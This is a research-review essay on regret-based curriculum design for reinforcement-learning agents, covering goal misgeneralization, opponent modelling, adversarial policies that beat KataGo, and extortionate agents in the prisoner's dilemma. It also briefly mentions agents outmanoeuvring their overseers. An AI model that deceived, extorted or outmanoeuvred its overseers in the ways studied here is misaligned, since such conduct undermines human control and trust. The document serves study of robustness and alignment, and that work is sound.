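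In theory, the oscillation has an equilibrium. If we ignore navigation and the student eats the banana with probability *b*, its regret is 3*b* on apple levels and 10(1 − *b*) on banana levels. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *b* = 10/13, where both are about 2.31. The student has no reason to change only if the generator keeps the share of apple levels at exactly 10/13. Both fruits then give the same average reward, so the student would gain nothing from knowing the generator's frequencies perfectly. In real use, with apples correct 70% of the time, this mixed policy would get an average reward of 2.79, less than the 3.0 from always eating the banana. Jiang and colleagues don't report a curriculum that reached this equilibrium.

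### Black ice

In the second experiment, the student steers a racing car seen from above. Any tile of the track may have invisible black ice, on which the car can neither accelerate nor brake. In real use, each track's ice rate is drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, so on average about 6% of tiles are icy. The students trained for 5 million steps and then drove Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than any in training. The table gives their average returns over ten runs, with standard errors. SAMPLR is the corrected method that Jiang and colleagues propose.

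| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Replay | Replay with true ice rates | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates (about 6%) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

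Ordinary replay has the lowest average in every row, but some of the gaps are weak evidence. Under the true ice rates, it trails random levels by 38 points, with a standard error of about 31 on the difference. Replay students also received half as many updates as random-level students, because they learned from only half of their episodes. The better comparison is again between the two kinds of replay, which differ in whether the curriculum controls the ice. The gap between them is 75 points under the true rates, more than three standard errors, but at 40% ice they are too close to tell apart.

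Jiang and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a self-driving car whose curriculum favours icy roads, so that it comes to assume ice is common and drives slowly in fair weather. Surprisingly, replay in their experiment showed students less ice than random selection did. They suggest this is probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, so a poor drive on one of them loses more return and produces more regret. Anyone who assumed that an adversary makes things difficult would have predicted too much ice. To predict this generator correctly, they would have needed to know how it scored levels.

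This experiment is weaker evidence of a prior than the fruit experiment. A student that has seen little ice has had little practice on it, so its low returns could come from poor skill as easily as from optimism about the road. The fruit task avoids this problem because eating a banana takes no more skill than eating an apple. The driving student also had no memory, unlike the fruit student, which had a recurrent network. It saw only the current view and a dashboard showing its latest action and return, so it couldn't keep track of how icy the road had been.

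### Correcting the frequencies

The simplest fix is to stop the curriculum from setting the hidden feature and to draw it at its true rate instead. This worked in the fruit task and under normal ice. But the curriculum then can't give students extra practice on unusually icy tracks, and at 40% ice, students trained this way earned 75, while those trained with SAMPLR earned 195.

SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks, then corrects what the student learns on them by using what Jiang and colleagues call fictitious transitions. Suppose the car is on an icy track that the curriculum picked for replay, and it has crossed 20 tiles, five of them icy. The algorithm computes what someone who knew the true distribution of ice rates would now believe about the remaining tiles. Updating a Beta(1, 15) prior with five icy and fifteen clear tiles gives Beta(6, 30),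 which has an average ice rate of 1/6, though the actual track may have far more ice. A second simulator then copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on every unvisited tile according to this belief. It simulates the student's action, and the training update uses the resulting reward and next state. The student therefore encounters the situations that icy tracks produce, but learns what to expect there from realistic ice rates.

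Jiang and colleagues prove that, for every history that training reaches, a policy optimal on these transitions is also optimal under the true frequencies. If the curriculum also picks the levels with the highest regret, a policy within ε of optimal on those levels is within ε of optimal on every level, including rare ones. The method needs the true frequencies and a simulator that can jump to any state. The experiment supplied both exactly, so it doesn't show how well the method works with estimates. With these advantages, SAMPLR, which had shown its students more ice per tile driven, matched the simple repair under the true rates and did significantly better than the other methods at 40% ice and above.

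The correction changes only the odds of hidden features. The curriculum still favors high regret and adapts to the student. Since correcting the odds was enough to recover good performance in ordinary conditions, distorted odds are enough to explain what went wrong, without assuming that the students represented regret or the generator's method of increasing it.

Both experiments also used generators that select from random levels, so the generators' habits are only skews in that selection. Jiang and colleagues did not test a trained designer such as PAIRED's, which might produce more elaborate patterns, for instance in where it places the goal relative to the walls. A student might learn more from those patterns.

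A student can follow a shifting distribution without anticipating it. If it has recently met many apple levels, ordinary updates will push it towards the apple. A student that predicted the curriculum would move earlier, expecting apple levels because it had been eating bananas. An experimenter could distinguish the two by recording the student's choices throughout training and checking whether they change before or after the mix of levels does. Jiang and colleagues describe the generator as a co-player to explain their method, but they did not look for a representation of that player in the student. Their findings support a learned prior over levels and leave the existence of a goal model untested.

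### Whether regret removes the habits it creates

A regret-maximising generator may also discourage the student from learning its habits. If a student relies on some regularity in the levels, a level that breaks the regularity will lower the student's return, and the generator gets more reward for producing such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in a setting where the regularity leads the student to the wrong goal.

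Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designer didn't intend. In one example, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all training mazes, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals.

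Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training mazes distinguish the goals. A mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner is optimal in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training gets only to within 0.01 of the best average, it may well produce this mouse. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this. Whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than training's margin of error, some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal on every level. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

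The second theorem concerns a student whose largest regret on any level is within ε of the smallest achievable. The student's regret on a mixture of levels cannot exceed its largest regret on a single level. If the student sees the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the smallest achievable largest regret is zero. The student's return is then within ε of the best possible on any mixture, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. This holds only if the generator can produce distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them.

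Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their experiments in three kinds of fully visible maze, each 13 by 13 tiles. One had the cheese in the corner, and another had it on a dish, with the dish as the wrong goal. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Most training mazes of this third kind had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense, while the test mazes had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They compared random levels with robust Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, and ran each of these two methods with two measures of regret. One measure subtracted the student's current average return from the highest return it had achieved on the level. The other used the true best return instead, which they calculated for each maze.

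Students trained on random levels learned the right goal only when about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, or about 1% in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded well below that. ACCEL with the exact regret measure succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. In most cases the regret-based generators used distinguishing levels much more often than the random source produced them, as the theory predicts. Longer training on random levels helped less. In the dish mazes it eventually worked when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps gave less protection than most regret-based methods gave in 200 million. Generators that minimised the student's return did not help. In the corner mazes, usually about 80% of the levels they stored for training were unsolvable, and their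 students did poorly even in ordinary mazes.

The random-level results also suggest that a student can absorb a regularity even when nothing is hidden, because giving up the habit would gain it too little during training. These mazes are fully visible, so the frequency of each level makes no difference to the best policy. Yet students still went to the corner when the cheese was in plain view elsewhere, and they reached it too reliably to have just been lost in an unfamiliar maze. It isn't clear that this habit counts as a prior, since a student that expected cheese in the corner would behave the same as one that had simply come to seek corners. The regularity also came from a random source, which had no aim that the student could have modelled.

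Regret-based training failed in several ways. A replay method can only repeat levels that the random source has already produced, so it stopped working when distinguishing levels were very rare. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese out of the corner, so when the source produced no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could not create any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL taught the right goal even without distinguishing levels from the source. In the mazes with keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse than training on random levels. A student rarely earns a high return by luck when there are few chests, so the estimate misses the regret on the levels that matter. The thresholds also depend on how prominent the regularity is. In the dish experiments, six layers of the student's input showed the dish and only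 one showed the cheese. When a single layer showed the dish, even students trained on random levels did fairly well.

Hidden features also weaken the theoretical guarantee. If the student can't see the whole level, there may be no policy with zero regret everywhere. A third theorem therefore adds a term to the permitted shortfall, equal to the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret on the levels in actual use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't apply it to the fruit task, but the calculation is simple. The smallest worst-case regret there is 2.31. With apples correct 70% of the time, always eating the banana gives an average regret of 2.1, the lowest possible. The difference is 0.21, which is how much less the mixed policy earns (2.79) than always eating the banana (3.0). If apples were correct only 30% of the time, the loss would grow to 1.41 out of a possible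 7.0. A minimax regret student avoids depending on its generator's fruit frequencies, but it also doesn't benefit from the real ones.

Regret-based training therefore discourages a habit that lowers the student's return on some level, provided the generator can find that level and score it correctly. It can also introduce regularities of its own, such as the shortage of ice in the driving task. It has no effect on habits that never lower return. For example, if two routes to the goal are equally long, the student's regret is zero whichever it takes, so a habit of always taking the one its generator used to favour could survive any amount of regret-based training. The returns and solve rates measured in these experiments would not reveal such a habit, so finding it would mean recording which route the student takes.

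## The view that self-play teaches less opponent modelling than supposed

Anyone who asks whether a level generator still teaches a student to model an opponent is assuming that self-play does. There are two reasons to doubt this. In some games, a player can secure the best guaranteed result without knowing anything about its opponent. And some of the strongest agents trained by self-play lose to weak opponents that play in unusual ways. If self-play teaches little opponent modelling, replacing it with a level generator removes less of that skill than a developer might expect.

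### When a model of the opponent pays

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average payoff that one player can guarantee by playing an equilibrium strategy, whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is zero, and a player who picks each option with probability one third averages zero against anyone.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 a round, while the equilibrium strategy earns zero, so a model of this opponent is worth 0.25 a round. If the opponent mixes the three options equally, every reply averages zero and even a perfect model adds nothing. A model of a particular opponent therefore helps only when that opponent departs from equilibrium.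 Acting on the model is also risky, because a player who always plays paper loses every round once the opponent switches to scissors.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. An agent that reached one would have a strategy safe against every rival, and wouldn't need to identify the one it was facing. Before that point, each copy of the agent has habits that the other could exploit. But training can build the right reply to those habits into the agent's weights without teaching it anything that helps it predict a different rival.

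The view needs qualifying for games with hidden information, because a player has to judge what the opponent is hiding. Suppose there are 2 chips in a poker pot. The first player holds a winning hand half the time, knows whether it does, and may bet 2 more chips. The second player can't see the hand and must call or fold. At equilibrium, the first player bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones, and the second player calls half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first player has a winning hand after betting is 2/3.

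That 2/3 is a belief about cards, but it depends on an assumption about the opponent's strategy. If the first player never bluffed, the correct figure would be 1. Equilibrium play in poker therefore contains an opponent model, although that opponent is hypothetical and also plays the equilibrium. The second player's guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right, because calling half the time earns it 0.5 chips on average from this point whether the first player bluffs with all of its losing hands or none. If the second player knew that the first never bluffed, it could fold to every bet and earn 1.

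With three players, the guarantee can disappear. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. If all three choose at random, they break even on average and none can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. All three choosing heads is another. But if one player chooses at random while the other two always choose heads, the random player loses an average of one chip a round, even though everyone is following a strategy from some equilibrium. That player would break even by predicting the other two's choices and matching them.

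Agents with shared interests have a similar need to model each other. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use a foraging task in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Either goal will do, so each agent has to know or guess which one its partner will choose. The argument that agents don't need an opponent model is therefore strong for Go and weak for team games, which provide much of the evidence that agents do model each other.

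### What probes found in team games

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of 30 agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to capture each other's flags on randomly generated maps, and each agent saw only its own screen. Agents played with and against others from the population, usually ones of similar skill, so their training was more varied than self-play against copies of themselves.

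To find out what information the agents' memory held, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They applied each question to five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. For each feature they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the agent's memory state. They used 4.5 million game situations and tested the probes on episodes left out of the fitting. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing scores 50%.

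The probe scored 91% at detecting whether both flags were lying away from their bases for an agent from the population, and 70% for one trained by self-play. Some single units in the network also tracked other players. One was active exactly when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, and another responded to whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. Jaderberg and colleagues counted a unit as selective only if it alone predicted the fact with more than 97% accuracy.

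An agent can know such facts without doing much modelling of other players. The game displays flag status on the screen, so the agent may just be reading who has the flag. The gap between 91% and 70% also can't be attributed to varied opponents alone, because the two agents differed in network design and reward as well.

Decoding an opponent's position would be similarly weak evidence, since an agent could track an opponent as it would a rolling ball. An intention explains what the opponent will do next and what it would do if the situation changed. Suppose two opponents stand in the same doorway, one on its way to steal the flag and the other guarding the base. A position probe gives the same output for both, while an intention probe has to distinguish them by their earlier behaviour, and its output should still predict what each will do if the flag moves. Some of the 40 questions concerned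 the future, but only the next 20 frames, which is little more than a second at most. An opponent's position and direction of movement already predict a good deal over so short a time.

Studies of OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, come closer to testing whether an agent represents its opponent's intentions. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes decoders that predict, from an agent's memory state, which objectives its own team and the enemy team will take. As the agents trained, these predictions became more accurate and could be made earlier. But the test used 1,000 self-play games, in which the enemy followed the agent's own policy. An agent can predict a copy of itself from what it would do in the same position, and that may not help it with a different enemy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*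 (2019) describes predictions of who will win and of whether an agent will soon help destroy a particular enemy building. The second prediction concerns the agent's own plan, not its opponent's.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether people could exploit their agents. Two professional games testers played repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents on one complex map. After six hours they could win consistently, because they had studied the agents' preferred routes and drawn maps to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. On the fixed map, the testers were clearly modelling the agents. The agents could have responded only by noticing, within a five-minute game, that their opponents were avoiding them. Their losses suggest that they didn't notice, although they may have noticed and had no good response.

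### Weak players that beat strong Go programs

In Go, the whole board is visible and one player's win is the other's loss, so an equilibrium player would not need to model its opponent. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, learned through self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations, using the same network to choose the opponent's moves. KataGo therefore does have an opponent model, but its programmers built it in, and it treats every opponent as another KataGo. The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, but only because this speeds up training. KataGo doesn't use the prediction when it plays.

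Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. When searching, each adversary used KataGo's network to choose its opponent's moves, so it had a good model of its victim. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the program with this rule. It lured KataGo into building a large circular group of stones and then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo using ten million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often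 until one move before the capture. Human amateurs can still beat both adversaries.

The first adversary also won far more often when its model of the opponent was more accurate. Against KataGo with eight visits, it won 15% of games when it modelled KataGo as playing without search, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search as well.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with a circular attack under way. This stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer,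 to see whether the original design caused the weakness. The table gives results for circular attacks.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on circular positions, to December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on circular positions, to May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
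| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when its victim used 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already met, at least when it used some search. But it still lost to new variations on the same circular attack, even though human players find all the variations about equally easy to handle.

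These losses show that KataGo is far from equilibrium and that self-play left a serious gap in its judgement of positions. They don't show that it failed because it lacked a model of its attacker. Whether a group of stones can be saved depends on the board and the rules, not on who is playing, so a player that judged circular groups correctly could beat the attacker without knowing anything about its intentions.

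KataGo's losses to the attacker also show that self-play didn't give it a useful ability to recognize an unusual opponent. The attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, so a player who understood its habits could exploit them. KataGo's built-in model assumes that the opponent plays like KataGo, which this attacker doesn't. But KataGo had little opportunity to correct that assumption, because its weights are fixed and it carries nothing over from one game to the next. The result is evidence about one kind of self-play agent and doesn't rule out opponent modelling in agents that have memory.

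*Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes another experiment, a simulated game in which one humanoid tries to get past another. The paper compares a normal victim with a masked one, which received a typical starting position in place of its opponent's actual position. Masking raised a normal opponent's win rate from 47% to 78%. But against an adversary trained to exploit it, the normal victim lost 86% of games, while the masked victim won 99%. The normal victim had learned to use its opponent's position, but this hurt it when the opponent moved in unfamiliar ways.

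### Variety of opponents as a possible cause

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the circular weakness, because the weakness persisted after the change of network. An agent that only plays opponents that match its own strength and way of reasoning may stop exploring and settle on a flawed way of judging positions. They suggest training against a population of different strategies, but did not test this in Go.

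Self-play might also teach little opponent modelling because the opponents vary too little. If the rival is always a copy of the agent, the agent can learn one good way of playing against it. It needs to work out who it is facing only if opponents differ in ways that change its best reply. The earlier argument about hidden features of a level applies here too, with the opponent's strategy as the hidden feature.

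Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Over 100 rounds, always defecting earns 200 against an opponent who always cooperates. Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, always defecting earns only 2, while always cooperating earns 100. A player therefore gains a lot from finding out early which kind of opponent it has.

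Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against an opponent with a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and had to infer from the moves which kind it was facing. In a separate test, agents trained only against the fixed strategies learned to recognize an opponent and switch to the best reply within a single game. When training included both kinds of opponent, the learners ended up cooperating with each other.

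Weis and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they kept the variety of opponents but told the agent at the start which one it faced, so it had nothing to infer. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies. The learners ended up defecting in both. The first control suggests that cooperation depended on having to infer the opponent, and not on variety alone. The second is harder to interpret for one of the two learning methods, because it also changed the data used to pretrain the network. The other method used no pretraining, and its learners also defected.

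Their explanation is that an agent that adapts during a game can be manipulated. When they froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, choosing moves that pushed it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although with the second learning method some pairs later went back to defecting. The extortionate agent behaves almost as if it had an adaptation model, since its moves exploit how its opponent will respond. Here the opponent responds within the same episode, so the agent's reward includes the benefit.

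Variety may still not be enough if the agent can't use what it learns. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied this in Overcooked, a cooperative game about making and serving soup. Partners differed in how quickly they could do each of two jobs. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, but it received no reward for predicting its partner. The researchers used linear probes to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory.

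At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. They improved as the agent gained experience of its partner, and were most accurate for agents trained with varied partners. They did much worse for agents that trained with the same variety but couldn't choose their partner's job. Accuracy also rose for agents trained with only one partner, even though those agents had no need to distinguish between partners. Some of what the probes detected may therefore have been a record of recent events, such as how much soup was ready, which would have been easy to mistake for a learned partner model without these controls.

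Varied opponents also help agents that are designed to model their opponents. Jing, Li and colleagues, in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, generated a growing set of opponents that differed in strength and style. Agents trained on this set coped better with unfamiliar opponents than agents trained on a fixed set. But the agents received records of their opponent's earlier play as input, so the experiment doesn't show that variety alone leads agents to model opponents.

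Variety in levels can sometimes replace variety in partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play across many generated kitchens worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with varied partners did. But in a foraging task, Zhang and colleagues found that self-play agents trained with varied goal locations could handle new locations but did worse with new partners. When locations and partners were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with variety in both. The agents trained with both also had to predict the next state of the game, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

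A high score with an unfamiliar partner doesn't prove that an agent is modelling that partner, whether it trained with varied partners or on varied levels. The agent may have learned a habit that works with most partners, such as always going to the nearer goal. Varied levels could make such habits more useful and reduce the need to identify a partner.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

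These results suggest that simply comparing a self-play agent with a PAIRED student would reveal little about the effect of replacing a rival with a level generator, because several other things that affect modelling could also differ. Both agents would need the same network, including its memory, the same view of the environment, and the same number of training updates.

The two kinds of training should also be equally varied. An agent trained against 30 different rivals has more reason to identify its opponent than a student trained by one generator. It would be fairer to compare training against one rival with training by one generator, or a population of rivals with a population of generators. Both agents should also train on an equally wide range of mazes. Otherwise the generator's student might do better with unfamiliar opponents only because it had learned more general habits.

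A correct prediction should also be worth the same to both agents. If the student trains on the two corridors described earlier, an experimenter could give the self-play agent a rival that hides the goal in one of the same corridors after play begins, with the same odds and the same penalty for a wrong guess. If the self-play task offered a larger reward for prediction, a better opponent model would show only that the agent had more reason to learn one. The self-play game should also be competitive, because a regret-maximising generator is an adversary, whereas an agent in a cooperative game needs to predict its partner in order to coordinate. The equilibrium argument also applies to a student and its generator, so the two training processes should be about equally far from equilibrium when compared.

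Finally, both agents should face the same tests. Probes should predict what an adversary will do in a new situation, because the agent may already see the adversary's position or past actions. The experimenter should also run the probes on untrained agents and on agents that had no reason to model anyone, to measure how much information enters memory without learned modelling. Behavioural tests should pair each agent with adversaries that look alike at first but call for different replies. The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to this design because it varies partners and environments separately. But its agents cooperate and its levels are drawn at random, so it doesn't compare an adversary that moves during play with one that chooses the level beforehand.

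## What changes when the adversary picks the level instead of moving in the game

Rivals and level generators act at different times, but one mathematical description can cover both. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the generator as a second player in the student's episode. It makes design moves at the start, such as placing the walls and the goal, and does nothing on later turns.

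### The generator as a player that moves first

Jiang and colleagues use this description to connect SAMPLR, their method for correcting distorted frequencies, with a way of training cooperative agents. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) developed the cooperative method in *Off-Belief Learning* so that agents would work well with partners they had never trained with. They tested it in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints.

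If a partner tells you one of your cards is green, you know it is green. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information. If the two of you have agreed to give colour hints only about playable cards, you also know you can play it. Agents trained by self-play develop many such conventions, which vary unpredictably between training runs. An agent that relies on them does badly with a partner from another run, or with a person.

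Reading a convention requires a model of the partner. Setting aside what the colour itself reveals, suppose half of the cards you might be holding are playable. If your partner hints only about playable cards, a hint raises the probability that yours is playable to 1. If your partner hints at random, the probability stays at one half, because the hint is equally likely whether or not your card is playable. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed base policy had chosen them, but to plan as if everyone will play well from now on. When the base policy is random, the agent uses what a hint states but infers nothing from the partner's decision to give it.

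Hu and colleagues prove that a given base policy always leads to the same final policy, so agents from separate training runs should be compatible. Without conventions, their agents scored 20.92 out of 25 in Hanabi. The researchers can then restore the missing inferences about a partner's moves one level at a time. A second agent takes the first agent's policy as its base and so assumes its partner had sensible reasons for its past moves. If the partner passes up a move that looked useful, the second agent infers the partner probably knows of a reason against it.

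Jiang and colleagues point out that SAMPLR's fictitious transitions are equivalent to those in off-belief learning. In curriculum learning, the past moves are the generator's design choices. SAMPLR's base policy is an imaginary generator that produces each hidden feature at its true rate, and the student learns to act as if that generator had built the level. A student's prior over levels and a Hanabi player's conventions therefore both depend on inferring something hidden from another player's past choices.

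Jiang and colleagues conclude that single-agent curriculum learning is inherently a multi-agent problem, so each field can borrow the other's solutions. This is mathematically right, since the student's best action can depend on the generator's policy. But game theorists also treat the shuffling of a deck as a move by a player called nature, and card players don't need to model nature as having intentions. Unlike a deck, a generator adapts to the student between episodes, which a description of one episode leaves out.

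Part of off-belief learning also has no counterpart in a maze. A Hanabi player has to interpret its partner's past moves and plan around future ones, but a maze student has only past moves to interpret because the generator does nothing after building the maze. So even if the generator counts as a player, the student still has no reason to predict its reactions within an episode.

### What an early commitment rules out

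Because a generator fixes the whole level before the student takes a step, the student could in principle discover anything it doesn't know about the level by exploring. A rival makes decisions during the game, so an agent facing one is also uncertain about choices the rival hasn't made yet. The agent can't discover those choices by exploring, and has to predict them or prepare for several possibilities.

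A rival in a game usually sees at least some of what the agent does and can respond to it, whereas PAIRED's maze generator doesn't observe the student and adapts only between rounds. An agent can also try different actions within one game and see how the rival responds to each. A maze student gets one finished maze per episode, so it never sees what the generator would have built for a student that behaved differently.

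Within an episode, only the generator can deceive. If a student has learned that long corridors lead to goals, the generator can increase the student's regret by building a long corridor that leads nowhere and putting the goal round the nearest corner. The student cannot mislead the generator or provoke it into a mistake, because the generator has no decisions left to make once the episode starts. At most, the student's behaviour could change which levels it gets later.

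If this reasoning is right, training on generated levels can teach a student to resist misleading evidence without giving it practice at misleading anyone. That would be an advantage over self-play for a developer who worries about agents outmanoeuvring their overseers, but no experiment here has measured it.

### One junction, two adversaries

A small invented game shows how the timing of the adversary's choice affects what the student can gain. The student stands at a junction, with a goal hidden to the left or the right. The student scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going to the wrong side.

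Suppose first that a generator fixes the side before play begins. Let *p* be the probability that the student goes left. On a left level, its average return is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 2(1 − *p*). On a right level, its regret is 2*p*. The student minimizes its worst-case regret at *p* = 1/2, where both regrets are 1. The generator must also choose each side half the time, or the student could do better by changing *p*. At this equilibrium the student earns zero on average, and knowing the generator's frequencies would not help it.

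If the generator instead chooses left 70% of the time, a student that always goes left earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A prior over levels is then worth 0.4 an episode while those odds hold. The student needs only the frequency and gains nothing more from knowing why the generator favours the left. The student's first step doesn't move the goal, so stepping left and then turning round to go right would earn −0.4 on average, the same as going right from the start.

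Now suppose the adversary waits until the student has taken one step into either corridor, then puts the goal at the end of the other one. The student still can't see the goal but may turn round once. Walking straight on earns −1, while stepping left as a feint and then going right earns +1. If the student's first steps go left and right equally often, the goal is on the left half the time, as in the earlier equilibrium. Knowing that frequency therefore doesn't help the student, which can do better only by anticipating how the adversary will respond to its step. The generator that fixed the side in advance did not reward such anticipation.

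The feint works because this adversary follows a fixed rule. If the adversary learned to expect feints, it could put the goal on the side of the first step. At equilibrium it would choose each side half the time whatever the student did, and the average return would be zero again. As in other zero-sum games, modeling the adversary helps the student only when the adversary departs from equilibrium. The feint also requires the adversary to commit before the student's last decision. If the adversary could wait until after the student turned, the student would lose every time, however well it predicted the response.

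A student could also learn "step left, then turn" as a routine without representing an adversary. To test for such a representation, an experimenter could first teach the student elsewhere that a screen blocks the adversary's view, then put a screen in front of the junction. If turning round slightly reduces the reward, a student that understood why the feint worked should stop feinting, because an adversary that can't see the first step can't respond to it, while a student that had only learned the routine would keep feinting.

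### What the regret payoff adds

In a zero-sum game, a rival gains whatever the agent loses, but a regret-maximising generator in the standard maze gains nothing by walling off the goal. Dennis and colleagues found that the passable routes in PAIRED's mazes grew longer as training went on.

A student could therefore come to expect that its maze has a solution, although this is inferred rather than measured. The expectation would be a prior over levels, but it would reflect the generator's objective. Suppose the student has found dead ends in three of four corridors. In a random maze, the goal may be unreachable. In a maze from a regret-maximising generator, it is probably at the end of the fourth corridor. The student's behaviour in the standard maze wouldn't reveal this expectation, because a failed search carries no penalty and the student should try the fourth corridor in either case.

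The belief would affect behaviour if searching carried a penalty, but the penalty would also change which levels the generator gains from. Suppose the student can quit and receive 0, or accept a penalty of 0.2 to search for a goal worth 1, and cannot tell beforehand whether the goal is reachable. If the student always searches, its regret is 0 when the goal is reachable and 0.2 when it isn't, because it should have quit. The generator would then choose unreachable goals. At equilibrium, the student searches 80% of the time, its regret is 0.16 on both kinds of level, and only 20% of levels have a reachable goal. A generator that maximises regret reliably favours solvable levels only when the student loses nothing by trying an impossible one.

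### Levels that the student cannot tell apart

The regret payoff also affects how often the student needs a prior. When two levels look the same but require different actions, as in the fruit task, some regret remains however long the student trains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that a regret-maximising generator will concentrate on such levels.

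Their main example is a junction like the one above, which they call a T-maze, with the same rewards of +1 and −1. The generator can choose either of two T-mazes or an ordinary maze, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns nothing. A student that guesses at the junction has a regret of 1, while its regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, even if it always fails. At equilibrium, the generator picks each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation, because the student has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes and gets no practice in mazes it could still master.

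Beukman and colleagues tested robust Prioritized Level Replay with exact regret scores, so errors in estimating regret could not explain the results. In the T-maze experiment, replay came to train students almost entirely on T-mazes, and the students did poorly on a standard set of test mazes. In a second experiment, the generator could blank out the student's observations, and replay selected almost only levels with blanked-out observations. These students still solved many of the test mazes, but they did worse than students trained with the paper's new method.

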